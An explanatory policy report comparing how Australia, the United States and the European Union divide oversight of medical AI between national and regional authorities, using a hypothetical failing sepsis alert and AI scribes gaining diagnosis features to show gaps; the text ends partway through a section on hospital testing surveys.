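# How divided responsibility between national and regional authorities affects oversight of AI

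## Who regulates medical AI in Australia, the United States and the European Union

Medical AI is software for patient care that produces predictions, recommendations or text using patterns learned from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Hospitals and clinics already use it to look for cancer in scans, predict which patients will deteriorate, write up consultations and suggest diagnoses. Like drugs, devices, doctors and hospitals, it can injure people. Governments began regulating those for that reason long before medical AI existed, and the same arrangements now apply to it.

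In Australia, the United States and the European Union, an upper level of government decides whether a medical product may go on sale, and a lower level oversees most of the hospitals and clinicians that use it. The upper level is the Commonwealth (the national government) in Australia, the federal government in the United States, and the institutions of the Union in Europe. The lower level consists of the Australian states and territories, the US states, and the EU's 27 member states. These member states are sovereign countries, but they have handed over law-making power on medical products much as the members of a federation do.

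Lawmakers built the division between regulating medical products and regulating medical care around things like pacemakers and surgeons. AI systems fit it less neatly because a developer can change the software after selling it, and how well it works depends partly on the hospital that runs it. A single injury may therefore concern both the authority that regulates the product and the one that regulates the hospital, and it may be unclear whether anybody has to answer for it.

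### Three kinds of regulation

Product regulation sets rules for which products may be sold and what evidence is required. Authorities enforce these rules against manufacturers and suppliers, and their strongest sanctions are to keep a product off the market or remove it.

Practice regulation governs who may treat patients and how. It works mainly through licences, which doctors can lose if they practise badly.

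Provider regulation covers how hospitals and clinics are run. Governments enforce it through funding, accreditation (periodic assessment against a published standard), or ownership of hospitals.

The EU's AI Act calls the company that builds an AI system the "provider". Here, that company is the "developer", and the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is the "deployer". Medical device law in all three places uses the term "manufacturer". Australian law also has a "sponsor", the company legally responsible for supplying the product in Australia.

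| | Product regulation | Practice regulation | Provider regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Therapeutic Goods Administration (Commonwealth) | National boards and the agency Ahpra, under state and territory law | States and territories, using standards from a Commonwealth commission |
| United States | Food and Drug Administration (federal) | State medical boards | State licensing, plus federal conditions for payment |
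| European Union | Union law, which national authorities enforce | Member states | Member states |

The federal government writes the product rules for medical AI in Australia and the United States, as the EU does for its member states. Regulation of clinical practice rests on state, territory or member-state law. Responsibility for regulating hospitals and other providers is less clearly divided, because a government that pays for hospitals gains a say in how they run, even where the constitution leaves them to another level of government.

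### Australia

The Australian Constitution gives the Commonwealth no general power to legislate on health, so the Commonwealth regulates medical products mainly through its powers over trade and corporations. Most powers the Constitution does not list, including those over hospital management and professional licensing, stay with the states. The Commonwealth can also fund medical services and hospital benefits and attach terms to its grants to the states, which gives it influence over hospitals it does not own.

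Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), part of the Commonwealth health department, administers the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989. According to the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Act provides for assessment before a product goes on sale, continuing review afterwards, and corrective measures when a problem appears. The Act covers software that meets its definition of a medical device, and places the main duties on the manufacturer and the sponsor. It does not use the term "deployer", and the TGA concluded that it needed a further review to decide whether to amend the definitions or only publish guidance on how the Act's terms correspond to newer ones such as "deployer".

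National boards regulate doctors, nurses and other registered health professionals, working with the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra). The scheme is national, but its legal force comes from the states. Queensland's parliament passed the Health Practitioner Regulation National Law in 2009 and the other states and territories adopted it, Western Australia by passing its own version. New South Wales and Queensland kept separate state bodies for complaints.

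States and territories run the public hospitals and license the private ones. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a Commonwealth body that all the governments fund together, sets the accreditation standards. Independent agencies assess hospitals against those standards. If a hospital fails, the state or territory health department decides how to respond.

The Australian Department of Health's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) describes the result of this division of responsibility as "a complex network of both state/territory and national legislation". The department's review ran alongside the TGA's, and the scope of each closely followed the same division. The department examined Commonwealth laws on matters such as medical benefits, health records and aged care, left medical device software to the TGA, and noted that professional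 standards were outside its scope. The TGA recommended continued work with Ahpra and the safety and quality commission to align the governance of AI in clinical practice with its own regulation of products.

### United States

Congress regulates medical devices under its constitutional power over interstate commerce, though for decades it regulated them only lightly. A 1938 statute let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) act against a device only once it was on the market, and only if it was adulterated or misbranded. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* (Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues, 2026) describes how states began regulating devices themselves. California went furthest and required its own approval before sale. A federal committee later attributed 751 deaths and more than 10,000 injuries to devices over ten years.

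The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA the framework it still uses: three risk classes, review before sale for devices that need it, adverse event reports, and recalls. The same law bars states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. This bar rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Thomason and colleagues want Congress to pass a similar bar for health care AI, and they tell this history to support that proposal.

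In the United States, the states kept authority over medical practice. The Tenth Amendment reserves to them the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government, and the Supreme Court upheld the state licensing of doctors in 1889, in *Dent v. West Virginia*. State boards license and discipline doctors. The FDA's statute also bars the agency from interfering with a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient.

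Hospitals in the United States need a state licence, but the federal government also influences them through Medicare, its insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Medicare pays only hospitals that meet its "conditions of participation". Congress sets such terms under its power to spend. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers the conditions and relies on state inspectors and private accreditors to check compliance. Hospitals may refuse the money, though few could afford to.

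Other federal laws affect medical AI indirectly, through health privacy rules and the ban on deceptive trade practices. In *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of US law as of April 2019, McNair and Price (2022) also count the state courts as part of the regulatory system. State law sets the standard of care, and a developer, hospital or doctor who falls below it may owe the patient damages.

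### European Union

The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power. It adopted the Medical Device Regulation in 2017 under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers rules for the single market, and Article 168(4)(c), which covers the quality and safety of medicines and devices. However, Article 168(7) requires the EU to respect member states' responsibility for their health policy and for organising and delivering care.

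The first article of the EU's device regulation divides responsibilities between the EU and its member states. National law on the organisation, delivery and financing of care still applies, so a member state may, for instance, reserve a device for certain professionals or institutions, or require a prescription. It may also restrict the use of a type of device on grounds that the regulation does not cover.

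The EU has no equivalent of the FDA or the TGA for medical devices. Before sale, a "notified body" checks higher-risk products. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that member states designate for this work. After sale, each member state's "competent authority" polices the market. The EU therefore sets the law on these products, while member states do most of the enforcement.

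The AI Act of 2024, which rests mainly on Article 114, adds a second set of product rules and places some duties on deployers. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems will cover AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body must assess the device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that developers need, and had published one of the standards for high-risk systems by the time of the update.

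The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law, such as the device regulation, already protects people as well as the Act would, so that overlapping duties can be reduced. The amendment gives the AI Office, an arm of the Commission, exclusive power over many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. Medical devices are an exception and stay with national authorities. In *The AI Act*, Zenner (2024) puts the number of national authorities' tasks under the original Act at 88.

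### What an authority needs in order to act

Accountability means that an identifiable party must answer to an outside authority or a court for an outcome, and can face consequences. A hospital that apologises for an error, or a developer that quietly repairs its software, has not by that act alone been held accountable.

To be in that position, an authority needs four things. The first is the legal power to compel, restrict or punish the party concerned. The TGA, for example, pointed to products on overseas servers, where it may have no jurisdiction. Second, the authority needs to learn of the fault or injury in time to act. Third, it needs staff, money and enough technical knowledge to tell whether a faulty model or the patient's illness caused the harm. Fourth, it needs a reason to act, whether that is a legal duty, a mandate that its managers take seriously, or pressure from complaints.

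These four conditions are a working test for comparing the three systems, and no statute sets them out together. The European Union's device regulation comes fairly close. It requires member states to give their authorities "the powers, resources, equipment and knowledge" needed for their tasks. It also gives those authorities a reason to act, because they must evaluate a device if they have grounds to believe it may present an unacceptable risk. Elsewhere, the reason to act is often left to discretion, so it is the hardest of the four conditions to judge from outside.

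A single authority has to meet all four conditions. If one agency knows of a fault but has no power to order anything, and another could order a recall but doesn't know of the fault, nothing happens unless the first tells the second. An oversight gap is a use of AI, or a harm from it, for which no authority meets all four conditions.

### A sepsis alert that begins to miss cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. A hypothetical public hospital runs software that reads vital signs and laboratory results and warns nurses when a patient may be developing it. After a routine update from the developer, the software misreads the time stamps on some blood tests, and the alert no longer sounds for some patients. Nobody notices at first, because the software is also silent when a patient is healthy. Two patients receive antibiotics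 hours late, and one of them dies.

These are the main authorities that could respond if the alert went on sale lawfully and counts as a medical device in all three systems, which is not true of every such tool.

| System | Authority | What it could do | Who would have to tell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | TGA | Suspend or cancel the product's entry on the national register; require a recall | The sponsor; hospitals too, under a duty that Parliament enacted in 2023 |
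| Australia | State or territory health department | Order its own hospital to investigate or to switch the alert off | The hospital, under state incident rules |
| Australia | National boards with Ahpra, or the state complaints bodies | Caution a clinician; restrict or suspend registration | Employers and colleagues, if a clinician departed significantly from accepted standards |
| Australia | Accrediting agency | Withhold accreditation | The hospital, when assessors examine it |
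| United States | FDA | Order a recall; seize the product | The developer, and the hospital after a death |
| United States | State medical board | Discipline a doctor | The hospital, if it restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days; otherwise mostly complainants |
| United States | CMS | End Medicare payments | State inspectors and accreditors |
| United States | State health department | Act on the hospital's licence | The hospital, in states that require reports of serious events |
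| European Union | National device authority | Inspect; require correction, withdrawal or recall | The developer |
| European Union | European Commission | Restrict or ban the device across the Union | National authorities |
| European Union | National or regional health and professional authorities | Whatever national law on hospitals and licences allows | Depends on national law |
| European Union | Authority under the AI Act, from August 2028 | Require correction, withdrawal or recall | The hospital and the developer |

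In Australia, the state health department can act most quickly because it owns the hospital and can have the alert turned off there without any finding against the product. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) has wider powers, which apply to the product's sponsor and reach every hospital that uses the software. The sponsor must report a death or serious deterioration linked to a device within ten days, or within 48 hours if there is a serious threat to public health. A medical or nursing board would consider whether a doctor or nurse who relied on a silent alert practised to an acceptable standard.

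A US hospital that learns of a death its device may have caused has ten working days to report it to the FDA and the manufacturer. It reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, if it knows who that is. The manufacturer then has 30 days in most cases to report to the FDA. The FDA can act on a device update, but it does not supervise how the ward responded to it. The state and CMS do that, and CMS's conditions require hospitals to track adverse events and analyse their causes.

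The European Union's device regulation, as adopted in 2017, gives the developer ten days to report the death after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 15 days for other serious incidents and two days for a serious public health threat. A nurse who suspects the alert may write to the national authority. Member states must encourage such reports, but the regulation does not require nurses to make them. The authority must then inform the developer. If the developer replies that the incident was not serious, the authority can disagree and require a formal report. It can also open its own investigation. If it finds an unacceptable risk, the developer must apply the required correction to every copy of the product on the Union market and send users a safety notice.

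From August 2028 the AI Act will also place duties on the hospital. The European Commission's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the article that sets them out. The hospital must monitor the system as the instructions for use direct. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the developer or distributor and the authority without undue delay. It must also report any serious incident it identifies. The *Serious incident guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, covers the developer's separate duty to report serious incidents. For medical devices the Act narrows this duty to breaches of fundamental-rights law, because the device regulation already covers injuries.

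Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, these rules apply to a system already on the market before 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that day. For systems intended for public authorities, a category that may well include a public hospital's alert, developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For a private hospital with the same software, whether the rules applied would depend on whether the faulty update counted as a significant design change.

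## Software that falls outside the definition of a medical device

The hypothetical sepsis alert counted as a device in all three systems, so a product regulator could order a correction or recall. Much of the software in hospitals and clinics falls outside the definition of a medical device, which the upper level of government writes. Nobody has to check that such software works before it is sold, and its developer has no duty to report injuries to the device authority.

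All three definitions depend more on the software's purpose than on its technology. A program that turns speech into text is not a device, but the same program becomes one if its developer intends it to diagnose disease. The developer is the first to judge whether the software is a device. An authority may never examine the product unless the developer comes forward, somebody complains, or the authority searches for such products.

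### The four criteria in US law

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some "clinical decision support" software from the definition of a medical device. Such software helps health professionals decide on a patient's care, for example by listing treatment options. It is exempt only if it meets four criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

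1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable. A continuous glucose monitor produces a pattern, so software that analyses its readings remains a device.
2. The software displays, analyses or prints medical information. This can be about the patient, such as symptoms and test results, or general, such as clinical guidelines.
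3. The software supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. Software that gives such recommendations to patients or carers fails, so the exemption does not cover patient-facing chatbots.
4. The software enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, method, underlying data and results from validation studies. The FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion, because people tend to trust automated suggestions too readily, and more so under pressure. The sepsis alert would fail for that reason, even if all its inputs were ordinary test results.

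Congress allowed the health secretary to bring a type of exempt software back under device law, after notice and public comment, if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The department would first have to learn of the danger, and the usual device reports do not cover exempt software.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published new guidance on decision support software on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the current chairman of the Senate health committee had attacked the 2022 version for adding conditions that were not in the statute. The statute did not change. Guidance only describes for developers how the agency interprets the law and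 where it intends to enforce it.

The main change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* compares the 2022 and 2026 versions. In 2022 the FDA clearly treated software that gave the user a single, selected output as a device. In 2026 it kept the rule that a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" fails the third criterion. However, it said it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, an approach US agencies call "enforcement discretion". The FDA gave pairs of examples to show the limits of this discretion.

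| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still intends to enforce them |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis for the radiologist to finalise | Also analyses the image itself |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
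| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Chooses a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

Software in the left-hand column is still legally a device. The FDA keeps the power to act against it but has announced that it will not normally use that power, a policy called enforcement discretion. Of the four things an authority needs, this policy removes the reason to act, whereas the Cures Act exemption removes legal power. A patient might not notice the difference, but the FDA can end its enforcement discretion without asking Congress.

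Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", and the National Law Review found no explanation of how the agency would judge whether an option was the only appropriate one. The developer therefore makes the first judgement and has considerable discretion. In the antibiotic example, a doctor could often defend more than one drug for the same infection.

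The FDA issued companion guidance the same day on general wellness products, meaning low-risk products for purposes such as fitness or sleep, which it does not regulate as devices. Massaro and Ernst describe it as a response to uncertainty about wearables whose optical sensors estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose. Such a product can qualify if it is not invasive or implanted and poses no risk to user safety. According to Mondaq's *FDA relaxes restrictions over wearables and AI decision making tools*, it also must not provide ongoing alerts or monitoring for managing a disease. The FDA might therefore review a wristband offered for managing high blood pressure but not one that makes the same estimate for general wellness.

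### Australia's exclusions

In 2021 Australia excluded 15 types of software from regulation by the TGA, some because they did not meet the definition of a device and others because another body was supposed to oversee them. The list includes some consumer health products, calculators and laboratory information systems.

The TGA does not regulate excluded software, but exempt software, which includes some decision support tools, is still a medical device. Exempt software does not need an entry on the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods, but its developer must notify the TGA and be able to show that it meets the safety and performance requirements. Australia therefore keeps legal power over a type of software that Congress removed from the FDA's authority.

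The exclusion for digital mental health tools shows what can go wrong when one regulator withdraws in favour of another. In *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a presentation for the TGA, Harradine explains that the exclusion was meant to avoid duplicating standards that the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care was expected to apply. Those standards turned out to be voluntary and to cover mental health services, not the products. The TGA has found only a few tools that meet all the conditions of the exclusion, yet stakeholders still believe that it covers all digital mental health tools. In its July 2025 review, the TGA concluded that the exclusion was no longer appropriate and needed urgent review. When Harradine presented, the TGA was still working with an expert group on options to put to the public.

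Even software that meets the definition may reach patients without an independent check. The TGA noted that Australia classes AI that makes a prediction or prognosis as low-risk, so it needs no third-party assessment before use. It also noted that doctors increasingly use such predictions to decide who receives treatment. It recommended reviewing the classification later, when other countries were considering the same change.

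### AI scribes

Digital scribes, or AI scribes, listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes, and many also write referral letters. Doctors have adopted them quickly because paperwork takes up so much of their time. Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare* reports that Saeed Akhlaghpour, a University of Queensland academic who has studied scribes in healthcare, welcomed the TGA's attention to them because their use was increasing.

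Suppliers kept AI scribes off the register by describing them as transcription tools. In The Medical Republic's *How did AI scribes slip through the TGA loophole?*, TGA policy adviser Rebecca Bateson set out their argument that the software only records, transcribes or summarises what the doctor and patient said. A questioner at the conference where she was speaking objected that a scribe also selects what is important enough to write down, which is part of a clinician's work. Bateson said a scribe starts to be a medical device when it records a diagnosis or recommends a treatment that nobody mentioned.

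In its July 2025 review, the TGA reported that, according to users, AI scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments beyond those the clinician has identified. This indicates that these scribes are medical devices, need to be on the register, and are "potentially being supplied in breach of the Act". At that stage the TGA was relying on what users had told it, not on tests of the products.

The TGA also found problems with the definition of "supply", which determines who has duties under the Act. Lawmakers wrote it with physical goods in mind, but a doctor can now open a medical program in a web browser without anybody shipping anything to Australia. Stakeholders were generally confused about how the rules apply to online platforms, and it was unclear who the sponsor is when an overseas company's software reaches users through a platform run by an Australian company. Without an identifiable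 sponsor, the TGA may have nobody in the country to hold to account. The TGA recommended reviewing the definition so that it properly covers online access.

According to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026), the TGA then identified about 100 suppliers, sent them a voluntary survey and received 40 replies. It examined the 12 most widely used products and found that eight had functions likely to meet the definition of a device, two needed further information, and two were unlikely to be devices. Because the TGA chose the most popular products, its findings cover many of the scribes that patients encounter, but they provide little information about small suppliers.

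From 1 January 2026, the TGA (2026) also listed software as a medical device among its compliance priorities, alongside products such as weight loss medications and sunscreens. In August, Tracey Duffy, a senior TGA official, told a conference that after 12 months of discussions the agency was moving to compliance action against suppliers whose AI scribes worked as medical devices without approval. She expected some action within the next 12 months (The Medical Republic, *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*, 2026). According to Harradine, the agency's enforcement options range from warning letters to injunctions and criminal prosecution.

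Duffy also said that the TGA did not intend to introduce new regulations or legislation, only refinements. That leaves the 2025 finding on "supply" unresolved, because only Parliament can change a definition in the Act.

### Intended purpose in the European Union

The European Union's device regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. The manufacturer's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation define this intended purpose. Using general-purpose software in a hospital does not make it a device, and software for lifestyle and well-being is not a device either.

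The EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of the definition in 2017, in a case about French prescribing software. It held that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. It also held that if a program has several modules, only those with a medical purpose need to meet the device rules. The FDA lists notifications of drug interactions among the functions that can fall outside the US definition. The same software may therefore be regulated as a device in the EU but not in the United States.

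Rule 11 of the regulation determines the risk class of software that is a device. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa or IIb. All other software is in class I, for which the manufacturer normally declares conformity itself, without a notified body.

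The AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices apply only to devices that a notified body must assess. A developer who keeps a product out of the device definition, or in class I, therefore also avoids these requirements, unless the product falls under one of the Act's other high-risk categories.

### A scribe that gains a diagnosis feature

An AI scribe that only records consultations and drafts notes for the doctor to correct is not a device in any of the three systems. Its developer could later release an update that adds a panel of possible diagnoses and suggested tests, drawn from the conversation and the patient's record. The panel would appear on doctors' screens even though they had bought nothing new.

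| | Status after the update | Who examines the feature before use |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A device; exempt from the register if it meets the decision support conditions | The TGA, if the feature needs a register entry; nobody, if it is exempt |
| United States | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Nobody, if it meets them |
| European Union | A device, in class IIa or higher | A notified body |

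In Australia, under the TGA's current guidance on scribes, the developer must either stop supplying the product until it is on the register, remove the feature, or show that the product qualifies as exempt decision support. A disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis does not help, because the TGA also considers the product's design and how a reasonable user would use it. The exemption may be hard to obtain. The scribe must not analyse information from another medical device, which could rule out some test results in the patient's record, and it must show how it generated each recommendation. In its review, the TGA found that users could not always tell how scribes had selected or generated information.

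In the United States, the same panel could fall outside device law. It would meet the first three criteria for exclusion because a conversation is not a medical signal, symptoms and history are medical information, and the panel addresses a doctor. To meet the fourth, the developer would have to explain the basis of each suggestion well enough for the doctor to review it. If the panel named only one diagnosis, the FDA might still not enforce the device rules, provided that the alternatives were highly improbable. The developer can reach all these conclusions without telling the FDA.

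The European Union has the strictest rules for this update. A panel that informs diagnosis falls under Rule 11, so the developer needs a certificate from a notified body before offering it as a medical function. If the developer still calls the product an administrative tool, a national authority can dispute that description only after it notices the discrepancy.

All three systems therefore depend on developers to recognise when an update has changed a product's purpose. For this reason, Williams, Teague and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare software*, advise companies to build regulatory checks into each development cycle. Some developers don't know the rules, and Bateson said that people who write medical software think of themselves as software engineers, not manufacturers. Others have a commercial reason not to ask whether the rules apply. Doctors might alert a regulator instead, but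 the TGA found in its review that users of such software may not realise it is regulated either.

### Who oversees the tools that are left out

Consumer law gives regional authorities some power over developers. In Australia, a Commonwealth agency and the state and territory agencies enforce it together. In the United States, state attorneys general have used it against medical AI. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patient records for hospital staff, after alleging that the company had made misleading claims about how rarely the software produced serious errors. The company denied wrongdoing and agreed to tell customers more about how it measured accuracy. Consumer law worked in that case because the company had published a figure for its error rate. It would be harder to use against a developer that sold a poor product but made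 few claims about it.

Hospitals can set their own conditions when they buy software. In November 2026 Canberra Health Services, which runs public hospitals for the Australian Capital Territory, chose a scribe called MedTalk AI over its rivals. MacAndrew (2026) reports in *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe* that the product does not diagnose, triage or recommend treatment, and that clinicians must approve each note. The territory therefore chose a scribe without the functions that had concerned the TGA. But this protects only that service's patients, and only while updates do not change the product. Most Australian general practitioners work in private practices, which the states do not run and which choose their own software.

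When software is not a medical device, oversight falls on the professionals who use it. The TGA tells clinicians to check whether an AI scribe is a device, whether it is on the register, and whether an update has changed its purpose, and it holds them responsible for the accuracy of the notes. Ahpra and the national boards can discipline clinicians who neglect these duties, but they have no power over the developer. The TGA also reported in its review that some developers want health providers to verify the software's output while limiting access to information about the data behind it.

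Clinicians also check the notes less carefully over time. Bateson quoted a user who checked them thoroughly on the first day and then stopped because the scribe was so good. In her example, a scribe records a condition in the father's family as running in both parents' families. If the error passes into the patient's national health record, a doctor may rely on it years later with no reason to suspect the software. Boards and hospitals would be unlikely to hear of the error.

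Several bodies below the national level can act on part of the problem, but none of them tests an excluded tool for accuracy before doctors across a state or country start using it.

### The case for narrow definitions

The main argument for leaving software out is that regulators have limited time. Bateson estimated that the TGA has to regulate two to three million individual products. A regulator that examined every appointment reminder and dosage calculator would have less time for software that reads scans. Many of the functions the FDA leaves out, such as warnings about duplicate test orders, are simple and easy for a doctor to check.

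Cost is the other argument. The TGA thought developers probably saw the time and expense of regulation as out of proportion to the cost of writing the software. A small company may drop a useful feature rather than pay for a certificate, and patients then lose the feature's benefit. In The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*, software vendors said they wanted clear guidance so long as it did not stifle innovation.

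These arguments are strongest for tools whose mistakes are easy to see and whose functions stay the same. A scribe with a diagnosis panel meets neither condition, and the 12 products that the TGA examined suggest that developers' own judgement is not a reliable check. It might be reasonable to ask for less evidence before sale if somebody were monitoring performance afterwards. Duffy said that streamlining approval for AI products would depend on stronger monitoring once they were in use, and that "at the moment those mechanisms aren't in place".

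## Who checks an approved tool in the hospital that uses it

The weak monitoring that Duffy described affects approved software as well as excluded software. A device authority or notified body judges a product on evidence that the developer supplies, often from hospitals other than the ones that later buy it. Once a hospital installs the product, responsibility for how it performs there falls mainly on the hospital, its clinicians and the lower level of government that oversees them. There is no formal handover, and general rules about safe care apply even if no one at that level of government knows that the hospital has installed the product.

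### Where the FDA's authority ends

In 1997, the US Congress barred the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's use of a legally marketed device "for any condition or disease". A radiologist may therefore use software on children even if the FDA cleared it only for adults. Doctors call this off-label use. The FDA can act against a developer that promotes an off-label use, but it cannot stop the radiologist.

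In 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an FDA ban on electric shock devices for treating self-harm and aggression. The FDA had left the devices on sale for other purposes, such as helping people stop smoking, and the court held that banning only one use of a device unlawfully interfered with the practice of medicine. Congress changed the law in December 2022, and the FDA can now ban a device for particular uses, but only if it finds substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. A ban is therefore of little help against software that works well in most hospitals and poorly in a few.

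To supervise AI in use, the FDA would also have to monitor how people work with it, which Thomason and colleagues say raises privacy, security and practical concerns. State medical boards have authority over doctors, but they mostly respond to complaints about individuals and have no routine way of learning that a model has become less accurate.

Under the European Union's device regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. This rule might apply to a hospital that adopted a tool for a new purpose on all its wards, but national law on medical practice generally governs one doctor's decision about one patient.

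The Australian Act places its main duties on manufacturers and sponsors, so it has less effect on users. In its 2025 review, the TGA reported that users often applied AI products beyond their original scope, where nobody had validated their performance, and that some users did not know the products' limitations.

### Software that hospitals build for themselves

Some hospitals write their own software instead of buying it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of US hospitals' use of predictive AI, defined as statistical or machine learning models that classify patients or give them a risk score. Half of the hospitals that used such models in 2024 had developed at least some of them in-house. The share was 55% among hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 23% among independent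 ones.

The EU has an explicit exemption for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. Under the 2017 regulation, the institution does not need a notified body's certificate, but it must meet several conditions:

- The device must satisfy the regulation's general safety and performance requirements.
- The institution must not transfer it to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
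- It must work under a quality management system, review its clinical experience with the device and correct faults.
- It must justify in its records why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It must publish a declaration about the device and give the national authority information on request.

The fourth condition is the most restrictive, because a hospital may lose the exemption when a company starts selling a comparable product. Member states may also add their own restrictions on in-house devices. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to medical devices only when a notified body must assess them, so an in-house model appears to be exempt from those requirements too.

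US law has no equivalent list of conditions for hospitals. The FDA does not treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers when they create software solely for their own practice, but it is less clear whether that covers a large hospital group running one model in dozens of hospitals. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated tests that laboratories design and run themselves. The court regarded those tests as professional services, not devices. Hospitals might make a similar argument about their own algorithms.

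Australia's TGA listed software that an institution develops only for its own use among the products that traditional supply controls do not regulate effectively. The Act's definition of supply includes applying a product in the treatment of a person, so it may cover a hospital that uses its own model on patients. The TGA did not settle this question, but recommended a review of the term "supply" that would also cover online products.

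### What changes after installation

Before a hospital can use an approved tool, its staff connect it to the hospital's records, choose who receives its output, and often set the score at which it raises an alert. Lowering that score on a sepsis alert would catch more cases but produce more false alarms. The same approved product can therefore behave quite differently in two hospitals, and the device authority may not know how either one has set it up. Unless somebody reports an injury, the authority may also not learn that a tool has become less accurate because the patients or the laboratory equipment have changed.

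*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how US hospitals govern AI, published from 2017 to January 2026 and selected from 1,065 records. The studies gave evidence of inconsistency between approval before sale and performance in practice, too little continuous monitoring, and failures to check results for subgroups of patients. Because the studies were of very different kinds, the review can't show how often approved tools underperform.

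Measuring performance after deployment takes data that many deployers lack. *Evaluation of a National Health Service Machine-Learning Model for Hypertension Case-Finding* assessed a model for finding undiagnosed high blood pressure one year after its deployment in general practice in north-west London, and compared its performance across demographic groups. This was possible because a regional database linked general practice, hospital, emergency and social care records for more than 2.3 million people. A single hospital often cannot find out what later happened to patients whom its model classed as low-risk.

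### What hospitals must check by law

Medicare's conditions of participation do not specifically require a US hospital to test an AI model on its own patients. The nearest federal duty is a 2024 anti-discrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which requires hospitals that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A model that was equally inaccurate for all patients could comply. Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, note that enforcement of such federal protections may change with the administration.

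In the European Union, the AI Act will require hospitals that use high-risk systems to assign trained people to oversee them. Where a hospital controls the input data, it will also have to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. These duties add to the monitoring and reporting duties that start in August 2028. The hospital must follow the developer's instructions, so how thoroughly it monitors a system depends partly on those instructions. The Act does not expressly require the hospital to measure the system's accuracy on its own patients.

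Australian accreditation standards require hospitals to manage clinical risks in general. In its March 2025 review, the Australian Department of Health found a lack of high-quality, up-to-date guidance on putting AI into practice. It suggested guidance on how to judge whether a tool suits a particular setting and how to monitor the accuracy of its output.

### How many hospitals test their models

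The best figures on local testing come from US hospitals, which the American Hospital Association surveys every year about their information technology. The 2024 survey ran from April to September. It went to each hospital's chief executive, with a request that the person who knew most about health technology answer it. Of the non-federal acute care hospitals, 2,253 (51%) responded. Chang and colleagues, who work at the federal health technology office that funded the survey, weighted the answers to represent hospitals nationally.

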